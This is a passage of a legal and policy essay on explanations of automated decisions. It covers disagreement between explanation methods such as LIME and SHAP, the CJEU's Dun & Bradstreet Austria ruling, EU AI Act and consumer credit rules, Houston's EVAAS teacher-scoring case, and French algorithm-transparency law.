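Explanation tools often disagree outside these studies too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods conflict over the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features.

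The researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their answers, the practitioners relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or admitted they did not know how to choose. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another treated it as a reason to approve it. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. This amounts to judging by plausibility, which does not guarantee that an explanation is true.

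A data scientist looking for faults in a model can investigate such a conflict, but a refused applicant never sees it, because the lender chooses the one explanation she receives. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company that makes diagnostic software and the doctors who use it both want explanations that reveal mistakes, whereas a bank that expects a refused customer to challenge its decision has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so.

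They start from the claim that there is no single true measure of how much each feature contributed to a complex model's decision. LIME describes how the model behaves for inputs similar to the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with a reference group. Both are reasonable measures, and they can produce different lists of features. The bank can therefore pick the list that suits it without saying anything false. The applicant can't run the model herself, so she can't find out that another accepted method would have named a feature she could have objected to.

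Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a model that predicts income from 12 features. For the same person, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while another method attributed the largest share to capital gains. On the German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

Settings within a single method can have the same effect. LIME's result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. If a model ignores card use up to 80% of the limit and penalises it heavily above that, then for an applicant at 70%, a narrow neighbourhood gives card use almost no weight and a wider one gives it a lot. SHAP's result depends on the reference group. Bordt and colleagues showed this with invented data on two groups of people, keeping the model, the person and the version of SHAP the same. SHAP attributed the model's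 output almost entirely to one feature when they compared the person with only her own group, and almost entirely to the other feature when they compared her with everyone.

Providers can also deliberately deceive explanation methods, but the argument holds even if they don't. It doesn't establish that lenders choose explanations in bad faith, and none of these studies looked for evidence that they do. The argument is based largely on examples, though later mathematical work has proved a more general limit.

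The tests in the FinRegLab study can separate good tools from bad ones, so not every explanation is equally defensible. But the four SHAP tools that did well on the complex models still disagreed on more than half of the features they named. A lender could run all four, send the most convenient list, and cite good test results for whichever list it chose.

How much this matters depends on the applicant's goal. If she is looking for errors in her file, she can check the features in the letter whichever method picked them, although the lender's choice may leave out the one that is wrong. If she wants to contest the decision, the lender she is challenging has chosen which features she sees.

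### Whether regulators could fix the method in advance

Regulators could take this choice away by prescribing the method, its settings, the reference group and the rules for grouping features. Regulation B is much less strict. It gives two example methods and allows similar ones. A prescribed method would only have to be reasonable and settled before the lender saw the results, even if other methods were also correct.

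*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* makes the value of such a rule clear.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a procedure that someone set without regard to the explanations it would produce. An examiner needs a record of that procedure to rerun it and compare the result with the explanation the lender reported.

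No method suits every model, as LIME's better performance on the logistic regression shows. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) therefore suggested that regulators begin by defining the qualities of a trustworthy tool. A binding rule would be possible but laborious, because it would need different methods for different types of model and regulators would have to keep it up to date.

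The choice of model is harder to control. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the records of diabetes patients. The models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain that prediction quite differently for each. A lender with several equally accurate models could adopt the one whose explanations looked most innocent, and an examiner would struggle to argue that a model that predicts well was the wrong choice. Agreement between explanation methods wouldn't rule this out, because *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a model so that the methods agree more. Still, switching models changes a lender's decisions as well as its explanations, so it has larger consequences for the lender than switching explanation software after a refusal.

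An examiner would also need to be able to run the model to check that the lender had followed the rule. Bordt and colleagues argue that someone with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance for discrimination. That is good advice for a regulator looking for patterns across many applicants. It is less useful to the applicant whose file wrongly lists one year in her job instead of twelve, since a model that passes every test for discrimination can still reject her because of that error. She needs to know which entries affected the decision in her case, and she would have a better chance of finding out if the lender could not choose the explanation method after the decision.

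## The Austrian credit score case and the European right to an explanation

American law makes a lender give its reasons but not describe its model. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets the subject of an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define that phrase, and lawyers disagreed for years about how much an organisation had to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest authority on EU law, ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

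### A €10 contract and a contradictory score

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

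D&B sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B added nothing to its explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected CK's request for enforcement because it thought the company had already done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

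The Vienna judges saw a clear sign that D&B's explanation was untrue, which was a worse problem than its being short. D&B had given CK information indicating that she had very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. If everyone aged 30 to 39 earned the same points, for example, she should be able to see that. The expert also wanted D&B to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information she was given.

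### Why the credit agency had to answer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to information about the logic involved in such decisions.

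The phone operator, not D&B, had refused CK, and it probably could not have explained a formula that D&B kept secret. If only the operator's refusal counted as the decision, D&B, which knew the logic, would have had no duty to explain it.

The CJEU dealt with this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. It held that calculating the probability that someone will make her payments is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it concludes, carries out or ends a contract with her. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for that ruling. The Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterwards, because *SCHUFA* did not settle how detailed an explanation has to be or what happens when the explanation would reveal a trade secret.

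### What the CJEU required

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The court drew "procedure" and "principles" from a comparison of the GDPR's translations. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The translations of "meaningful" also vary, from "useful" in Dutch to "relevant" in Romanian. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be understandable, useful and relevant.

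The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges relied most on the purpose of the right. In the case of an automated decision, its main purpose is to let the person give her point of view and contest the outcome, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, and the title of a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had stated that a right to explanation "does not exist" in the regulation.

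An organisation doesn't meet this duty by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it must still explain the system, however complex it is. The explanation must at least allow the person to understand which of her personal data the system used. Since it must also cover the procedure, it has to give some account of how the system used that data.

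For scoring of the kind D&B carried out, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The CJEU did not require that finding, and it left the Vienna court to decide what D&B had to tell CK.

A different part of Article 15 entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds on them, which lets them check it for mistakes. The applicant with the wrong job record could find the error this way, as she could in Colorado. The explanation should then show whether that entry contributed to the refusal.

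### Short explanations and substitute explanations

The ruling requires an explanation to be concise and to describe the process "actually applied". These requirements are in tension, and lawyers could cite each to defend a different standard of faithfulness.

A company that wants to send short explanations can find support in the ruling. The CJEU rejected exhaustive descriptions and quoted official guidelines under which organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. The court's suggestion about changed data comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 partly because they don't require explaining the model's internal workings.

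Even so, the American refusal letter naming card use and late payments might not be enough in Europe. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the letter left out three of the five features. A European lender could fix this with one more sentence, listing all five features and pointing out the two that counted most. The full list would also alert her to the wrong job record. For a model with 652 features, like the ones in the FinRegLab study, a full list would not be concise. The lender would have to group the features, and the CJEU gave no guidance on how coarse the groups may be.

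A single counterfactual has a similar weakness. Suppose D&B had told CK that she would have passed at a different address. She could then have objected to the use of her address, but she would not have learned whether her age or sex also counted. Those might be better grounds for contesting the score, and contesting is the purpose the CJEU put first. The court's suggestion doesn't clearly settle whether such an explanation covers enough, because it concerns the slightly different question of whether the explanation is transparent and intelligible enough.

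The suggestion makes more sense if D&B has to vary each piece of data it used and report the effect. CK would then learn which data counted and roughly how much. This would still miss some interactions, such as a penalty that either of two bad entries can trigger.

The words "actually applied", which appear in both the reasoning and the formal answer to the Vienna court, are a reason not to rely on another shortcut, the surrogate model. The letter that cited renting as a reason against the applicant is concise and easy to understand, but it describes principles the lender never applied and names data its model never used.

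CK's own case supports the same conclusion. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to determine whether D&B had given her a false account, but explained what would follow if she had received one result and the phone operator another. CK could demand the profile D&B made for the operator, because it is personal data about her. D&B would also have to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent her, so a clear description of some other calculation would not be enough.

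A company could reply that every short explanation is an approximation, and that a surrogate which nearly always agrees with the real model captures its "principles" well enough. This argument has some merit for tools such as LIME, which fit their formula to the real model's results for cases close to the person's own. But the ruling supports leaving out part of what the model did much more than it supports reporting something the model did not do. The content of the explanation matters more than the tool used to find it. If a lender uses a surrogate to pick out likely factors and then confirms on the real model that they lowered the applicant's score, its letter will be true of the model used for the decision.

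The ruling is best read as requiring a strictly faithful explanation but not a very complete one, although the explanation must identify the data used. It does not set a minimum accuracy or choose between explanation methods. As long as the explanation is true of the model the company applied, the company can still choose the one that suits it, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues identified.

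### The advocate general's demand for proof

Before the CJEU rules, one of its advocates general may give an independent opinion, which the judges need not follow. In his opinion on CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) proposed a test that was more demanding on two points.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour wanted the explanation to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, so that the person can understand what information the system used and how. Another advocate general, Pikamäe, had similarly proposed in *SCHUFA* that the explanation include the factors and their respective weights "on an aggregate level". Aggregate weights accurately describe the model but may not explain a particular refusal. For example, card use might matter most across all applicants, while one applicant is refused mainly because of late payments. Richard de la Tour avoided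 this problem by also requiring the reasons for the individual outcome. The CJEU's own standard doesn't mention weights, although many scoring procedures would be hard to explain without them.

In his view, the information must also be complete enough for the person to check that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria and the result. He stressed that a wrong credit score can prevent someone from getting contracts she needs for daily life. D&B's account would have failed this test on its face, because very good credit does not lead to the refusal of a contract costing €10 a month.

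The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell whether the decision was based on it. The CJEU answered that question together with two others and did not take up the advocate general's phrase. Its ruling obliges the company to describe the process it actually applied but doesn't expressly entitle the person to the means of checking this. That is a serious gap for someone in CK's position. She noticed that something was wrong only because the explanation contradicted the refusal, and a false explanation that fitted the refusal, like the letter about renting, would have given her no warning.

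Advocate General Richard de la Tour also concluded that companies need not disclose algorithms, since a person without technical training could not understand them. But the Vienna court's expert had reported that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and the rules for valuing each input. This is a problem for the advocate general's test, because without the formula she can check whether an explanation is consistent with the outcome but not whether it describes how the outcome was actually reached. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases might help people to understand a decision. He accepted that the information might sometimes be too limited for people to verify it, and that adding more could harm other people's rights. In those cases, he would rely on the courts and the data protection authorities.

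### What a court can see that the applicant can't

Under Austrian law, people as a rule had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or of someone else. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow the law to settle such conflicts in advance. A company that believes the required information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not withhold everything.

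This creates two possible recipients with different needs. The refused applicant gets an explanation short and plain enough for her to contest the decision. A judge or regulator may see the protected details and can appoint an expert to examine them, so the objection that a formula is unintelligible is weaker in their case. The applicant doesn't have to understand the full model as long as someone independent can check that her explanation describes it accurately.

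The check could follow the plan of the expert in Vienna. D&B would supply its formula, along with the data and scores of other people it had rated with the same rule (at least 25, according to Richard de la Tour). The expert would put each person's data into the formula and compare the result with the recorded score. If every score matched, and the formula also produced the score for CK that D&B had sent to the phone operator, it would almost certainly be the formula D&B had used.

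Comparing exact scores would make the expert's check stricter. Suppose D&B handed over a surrogate that agreed with the real model's accept-or-refuse result for 95% of people. If the expert compared only those results in 25 independent cases, the surrogate would match all of them about 28% of the time. A different formula would be far less likely to reproduce 25 exact scores.

The arrangement starts only when someone complains or sues, and most people refused a €10 contract will not spend years in court as CK did. The CJEU's wording also allows a narrow reading. Its procedure covers secrets contained in the information that the company must give the person. If the formula is never part of that information, a company could argue that the court has no need to see it either. Data protection authorities can get around this argument because the GDPR separately lets them demand all the information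 they need for their tasks.

The Vienna court worried that if only the judge saw the details, the person might be unable to tell whether the explanation was accurate or to argue that the score was wrong. A judge can confirm that D&B applied its formula correctly, but CK is better placed to notice that the formula misrepresented her circumstances.

### "Main elements" in the AI Act

Two newer EU laws also include a right to an explanation. One is Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

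That wording is closer to the American "principal reasons" than to the CJEU's standard. It allows the explanation to leave out minor factors and doesn't require a list of the personal data used. The deployer, the organisation that used the system to decide, must give the explanation. In CK's case that would be the phone operator, not D&B, so the operator would need enough information from D&B to answer her. Article 86 does, however, cover decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only those based solely on automated processing.

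Article 86 has no equivalent of the phrase "actually applied". But a factor that the system never used can hardly be a main element of the decision, so a letter based on a surrogate would be hard to defend here too. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the CJEU's standard should still govern cases like CK's.

It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under *Article 113*, the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems in areas such as credit, employment and education, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk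 systems and set the requirements for them and their operators. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, so the delay does not expressly cover it, and on paper the right has applied since August.

A lender could still resist a request by arguing that no credit model legally counts as "high-risk" until December 2027, because the rule that classifies it that way is among those postponed. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in an annex, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

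The lender's other argument is stronger. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date of December 2027, the amended act applies to operators only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Read literally, this means that Article 86 gives little to someone refused credit now, and may never cover an older model if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

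### Consumer credit and the changes still under negotiation

People who apply for consumer credit have stronger rights under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. These rights apply whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis for the decision. Applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

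The directive uses the word "logic", as the GDPR does, so courts may well apply the CJEU's standard to it. It also requires an account of how the automated part affected the decision as a whole, which neither of the other laws requires in this form. That would be useful where a loan officer looked at a score and then added her own judgement, because a list of the features behind the score would explain only the score. As a directive, it takes effect through each country's own legislation. It probably would not have helped CK, because it generally excludes contracts for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments while receiving them.

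A proposal known as the Digital Omnibus would amend several provisions of the GDPR, including Article 22. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament still lay ahead. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the running coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the text that the CJEU interpreted remains the law.

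A European Trade Union Institute study, described in the same coverage, concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used data access requests to defend their rights as workers. An explanation of a score is of limited use to people who can't also see the data behind it.

### Whether existing tools can meet the standard

The CJEU described the explanation a person should receive but not the software that could produce it. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined what European law requires of explanation methods in several areas, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The methods fell furthest short in correctness, also called faithfulness,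 and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

Their separation of legal areas fits the difference between the recipients of explanations in CK's case. A director who relies on a model's recommendation needs to know when to distrust it, while a refused customer needs grounds for an objection. An explanation of a prediction that helps one may therefore be useless to the other.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which legal scholars were shown the output of technical explanation methods for automated decisions, first in an online questionnaire and then in interviews. The results were mixed, and the researchers could not name one method from the study that complied with the GDPR. The scholars were well informed about explainability in general but had some gaps in their knowledge of the technical properties of explanations. These gaps matter for the CJEU's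 standard because a lawyer who doesn't know that a tool describes a surrogate can't object that it fails to describe the process "actually applied".

The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the ruling, so its participants judged the explanations without that phrase as guidance. Its results show how unsettled the law was then, and a similar study today might find more agreement, at least about surrogates.

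Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, connects the right to an explanation with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. On this view, a lender should consider whether it can explain a model before adopting it. A lender that chose a model it can't describe truthfully would have a weak excuse for not explaining it when an applicant later asked. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law should require a justification of the decision instead of a technical explanation.

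The United Kingdom's data protection regulator takes a more modest position. In guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI, it advises organisations that explain a model with supplementary tools, such as LIME and SHAP, to tell recipients that these tools give an incomplete picture.

Such a warning would improve the accurate letter about card use and late payments, because the applicant would know that other factors had counted against her and could ask about them. It would help much less with the letter about renting. An applicant who learns that the explanation is incomplete will still assume that what it says is true, and she may spend years saving to buy a flat that would not have changed her score.

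## Public decisions whose whole calculation must be open to checking: Houston and France

The American and European rules require an organisation to give a true explanation of a decision, but they don't clearly entitle anyone to redo the calculation behind it. Public authorities can be required to allow that. A federal court in Texas came close to requiring it of a school district that used secret scores to dismiss teachers, and French law requires agencies to tell a person, on request, how an algorithm worked in their case.

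### How Houston scored its teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, a method called value-added modelling. It licensed the EVAAS system from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the method. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The district then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio of 2 or more earned the highest of five ratings, and a ratio below −2 earned the lowest, "well below".

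Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, but between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers left in each of three school years. The local teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

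The district gave teachers a general description of the method and guidance on how to read their reports. Each teacher also received a list of the pupils linked to her and the share of their teaching she was responsible for. To recompute her score, she would have needed all those pupils' past and present results, the results of the pupils across Texas that EVAAS compared them with, and SAS's equations and code. SAS treated the code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district.

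The district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's report. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". Since an error about one teacher could alter another's score, a teacher would have needed every teacher's data to be sure her own score was right.

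### A true summary of a wrong calculation

Suppose, in a simplified version of the calculation, that the scores of a teacher's 25 pupils grew by 3.3 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.5. Her ratio is −2.2, so she receives the lowest rating. The district could tell her that it rated her on her pupils' growth, which fell 3.3 points short. That explanation is faithful and names the only factor in the score.

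But suppose someone had typed 41 instead of 71 for one pupil's latest result, lowering the class average by 1.2 points. With the correct result and the same standard error, the teacher's ratio would be −1.4 and her rating one step higher.

A longer list of factors would not help this teacher, because the explanation already names them all. She needs to see the 25 results. The loan applicant would recognise her wrong job record as soon as she saw it, but a teacher may not remember whether a pupil scored 41 or 71, and she knows nothing about pupils elsewhere in Texas. If the fault is in the code, even a complete check of the data would not reveal it. Someone would have to repeat the calculation independently and get a different answer.

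This is the argument for replicability, meaning that the affected person, or someone acting for her, can redo the calculation from the data to the result. Faithfulness is a weaker standard, because the software in this example did produce −2.2, so a faithful explanation repeats the mistake.

### What the court decided

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a teacher's job counts as property at least until her contract ends. Earlier rulings require a school district that dismisses a teacher to give its reason "in sufficient detail" for her to show any error. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found ample evidence that Houston had not met this standard.

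Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned about the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough and overturned the dismissals. Smith considered the teachers' argument stronger in one respect, because a second laboratory can repeat a drug test if it has the sample, but nobody without SAS's secret information could recalculate a value-added score.

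The district replied that the constitution doesn't require scores that people can replicate "down to the last decimal point". Smith pointed out that a hundredth of a point could separate two ratings. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe that an officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

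The opinion, dated May 2017, did not find the district liable. The district had asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case in its favour without a trial. Smith refused it on the due process claim and granted it on all the others, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be rationally connected with good teaching. On that question, the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

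Smith also defined accuracy narrowly, treating a score as accurate if properly working software applied the vendor's own method to the right data. A teacher who recomputed her score and found it correct could not have used this ruling to argue that the score measured her teaching poorly.

The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to use the method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers announced that this ended value-added dismissals in Houston "as a practical matter", because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Because of the settlement, no trial tested the claim. Other courts need not follow the opinion, and Smith noted that Wisconsin's supreme court had allowed judges to consider a secret risk score in sentencing, provided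 it didn't determine the outcome.

### What a French agency must disclose

France has turned a similar demand into a general rule. Since a 2016 law on digital government, an agency that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, or to help make it, must say so in the decision. The person can then ask for details. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists what the agency must provide in an intelligible form:

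1. how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
2. the data it processed and their sources;
3. its parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to this person;
4. the operations it carried out.

The duty applies even if an official made the final decision, and it also protects companies and associations. Agencies may withhold legally protected secrets.

If a French public lender had refused the applicant who scored 590, it would have had to give her the points for all five features, the data behind them and the rule for adding them up. She could have redone the sum and seen that the job record was wrong. It is less clear that the decree would help someone like a Houston teacher, whose score also depended on other people's data.

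France uses a system called Affelnet to help assign pupils to upper secondary schools according to a table of points. In 2021 a pupil with good marks got none of her choices in the first round. Her parents asked for the information behind the decision, which showed a 0 for her school results, and the authorities corrected the error. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's independent rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes the case. The ombudsman found that the decision had been fully automated, although the rules provide for a commission to assist the official in charge.

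A short letter naming "school results" would also have pointed the parents to this mistake, because the false zero was an obvious reason for the refusal. A letter stating that other pupils had more points would have been just as true but would not have helped them.

### The limit on self-learning systems

In 2018 France's parliament allowed agencies to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the change in decision 2018-765 DC because the law included safeguards. For example, a person can appeal to the agency, which must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. An agency also can't let an algorithm decide alone if explaining how it works would reveal a protected secret.

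The council added that the agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled her case. It concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. On this wording, an agency could still use a machine-learning model that it had trained, checked and left unchanged, but only if it could explain in detail how the model handled each case.

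That may be difficult. The ombudsman's report, *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (Défenseur des droits, 2024, English version), questions whether a machine-learning model can satisfy even the 2017 decree. That decree also covers decisions that officials make with an algorithm's help. The report cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks the exact weights will remain unclear and that explanation tools can only approximate them.

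An agency could publish all of a neural network's exact weights, but they apply to connections inside the network, not to features such as marks or income. To state the weight of a feature, the agency would need a method such as SHAP, whose results depend on its settings. The ombudsman therefore wants the government to determine which systems agencies can lawfully use, even as an aid to officials.

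### How far French agencies comply

Larger agencies must also publish the rules of their main algorithms, and many have not done so. The Défenseur des droits reports that some observers call this duty a "dead letter". Agencies face no penalty for ignoring it, although a decision can be void if it doesn't state that an algorithm was involved. A commission, Cada, gives opinions on requests for official documents, but agencies can disregard its opinions, so the person requesting the documents may have to go to court.

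Little had changed by March 2026, when Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of a volunteer group that tracks public algorithms, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. In the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), Pénicaud describes transparency as patchy and confirms that there are still no sanctions. The volunteers had listed 120 systems, while an inventory in the Netherlands contained 1,384. The French list doesn't aim to be complete, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much remains undisclosed.

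Most of this evidence concerns publication, and much less is known about how agencies answer individual requests like the one from the Affelnet pupil's parents. The ombudsman has received few complaints on the subject and notes that people usually object to a decision rather than the process behind it, which they can't see. Staff may also fail to recognise a request if it doesn't cite the relevant articles of the code.

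### Secrets, gaming and unreadable disclosures

Suppliers object that letting others replicate their calculations would expose trade secrets. Smith answered that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not dismiss people on the basis of them. The French council took the same view of fully automated decisions. This protects the supplier's property but leaves some products unavailable to governments.

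A less drastic solution is to have an expert inspect the system on the person's behalf and keep the details confidential, much as European courts can examine a secret without disclosing all of it. The expert needs the complete data and method, and preferably a working copy of the software. In Houston, the teachers' expert had considerable access to the code and still could not reproduce the scores.

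Agencies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Cada refused to release the model that France's family benefits fund uses to select claimants for fraud checks, because its variables and weights would show people how to avoid an inspection. It did allow the release of variables from models no longer in use. According to Pénicaud, the fund's model is a simple logistic regression that would be easy to explain, so complexity is not the reason for the secrecy.

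The worry is reasonable where people can easily misreport their circumstances. It is less convincing when a teacher wants to check test results that the authorities already hold. Access to old models is a partial remedy because researchers can check them for discrimination, but it doesn't help a claimant whom the current model has selected.

Agencies also cite security as a reason for secrecy. A court upheld the government's refusal to publish the algorithm of Parcoursup, the university admissions platform, because of possible security flaws, although Cada had favoured publication. Pénicaud replied that British officials prefer to fix such flaws and publish anyway.

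Even a full disclosure may be useless to the person who receives it. The Défenseur des droits accepts that what agencies publish remains largely inaccessible to the public. Sometimes the problem is the format. Penicaud, Domagala and Chignard recount that in 2016 the government released the code of Parcoursup's predecessor as scanned PDF files, which a computer cannot run. Someone else can read the code on the person's behalf, but this takes resources. In Houston, a union with 6,100 members had the means to fight the case with experts' help. A pupil's parents or a single benefit claimant would need a similar organisation behind them.

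Finally, critics can object that such rules would confine governments to simple models. This objection is stronger against the French duty than against replicability. An agency that must state the weight of each feature will find a points table much easier to defend than a neural network. But an expert with the data and a working copy of a complex model can rerun it as exactly as a simple one, even without being able to describe how it works.

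### Letting people test the system

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people usable evidence rather than better explanations. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision but still can't verify the score or try out alternatives. Stewart calls the powers to do both "evidentiary rights".

To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference, as people with access succeeded about 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none.

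These figures are weak evidence that access helps people win cases, and Stewart does not claim that it does. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to grant access. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so "access" partly measures how strong their case already was.

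The main proposal is a right to test the system after an unfavourable decision. The organisation would provide a copy of the model that made the decision, and the person could change her data and see the new result up to 50 times. She would not see the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not automatically reverse the rejection, but it would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

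The same test would work for the loan applicant with the wrong job record. She could enter twelve years instead of one and see whether her score reached 600, without relying on the lender to choose which change to report.

Stewart deals with gaming mainly through the limit of 50 queries. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives could run the tests. Organisations might also cheat by programming the test copy to behave better than the real system, so Stewart wants regulators to carry out unannounced checks.

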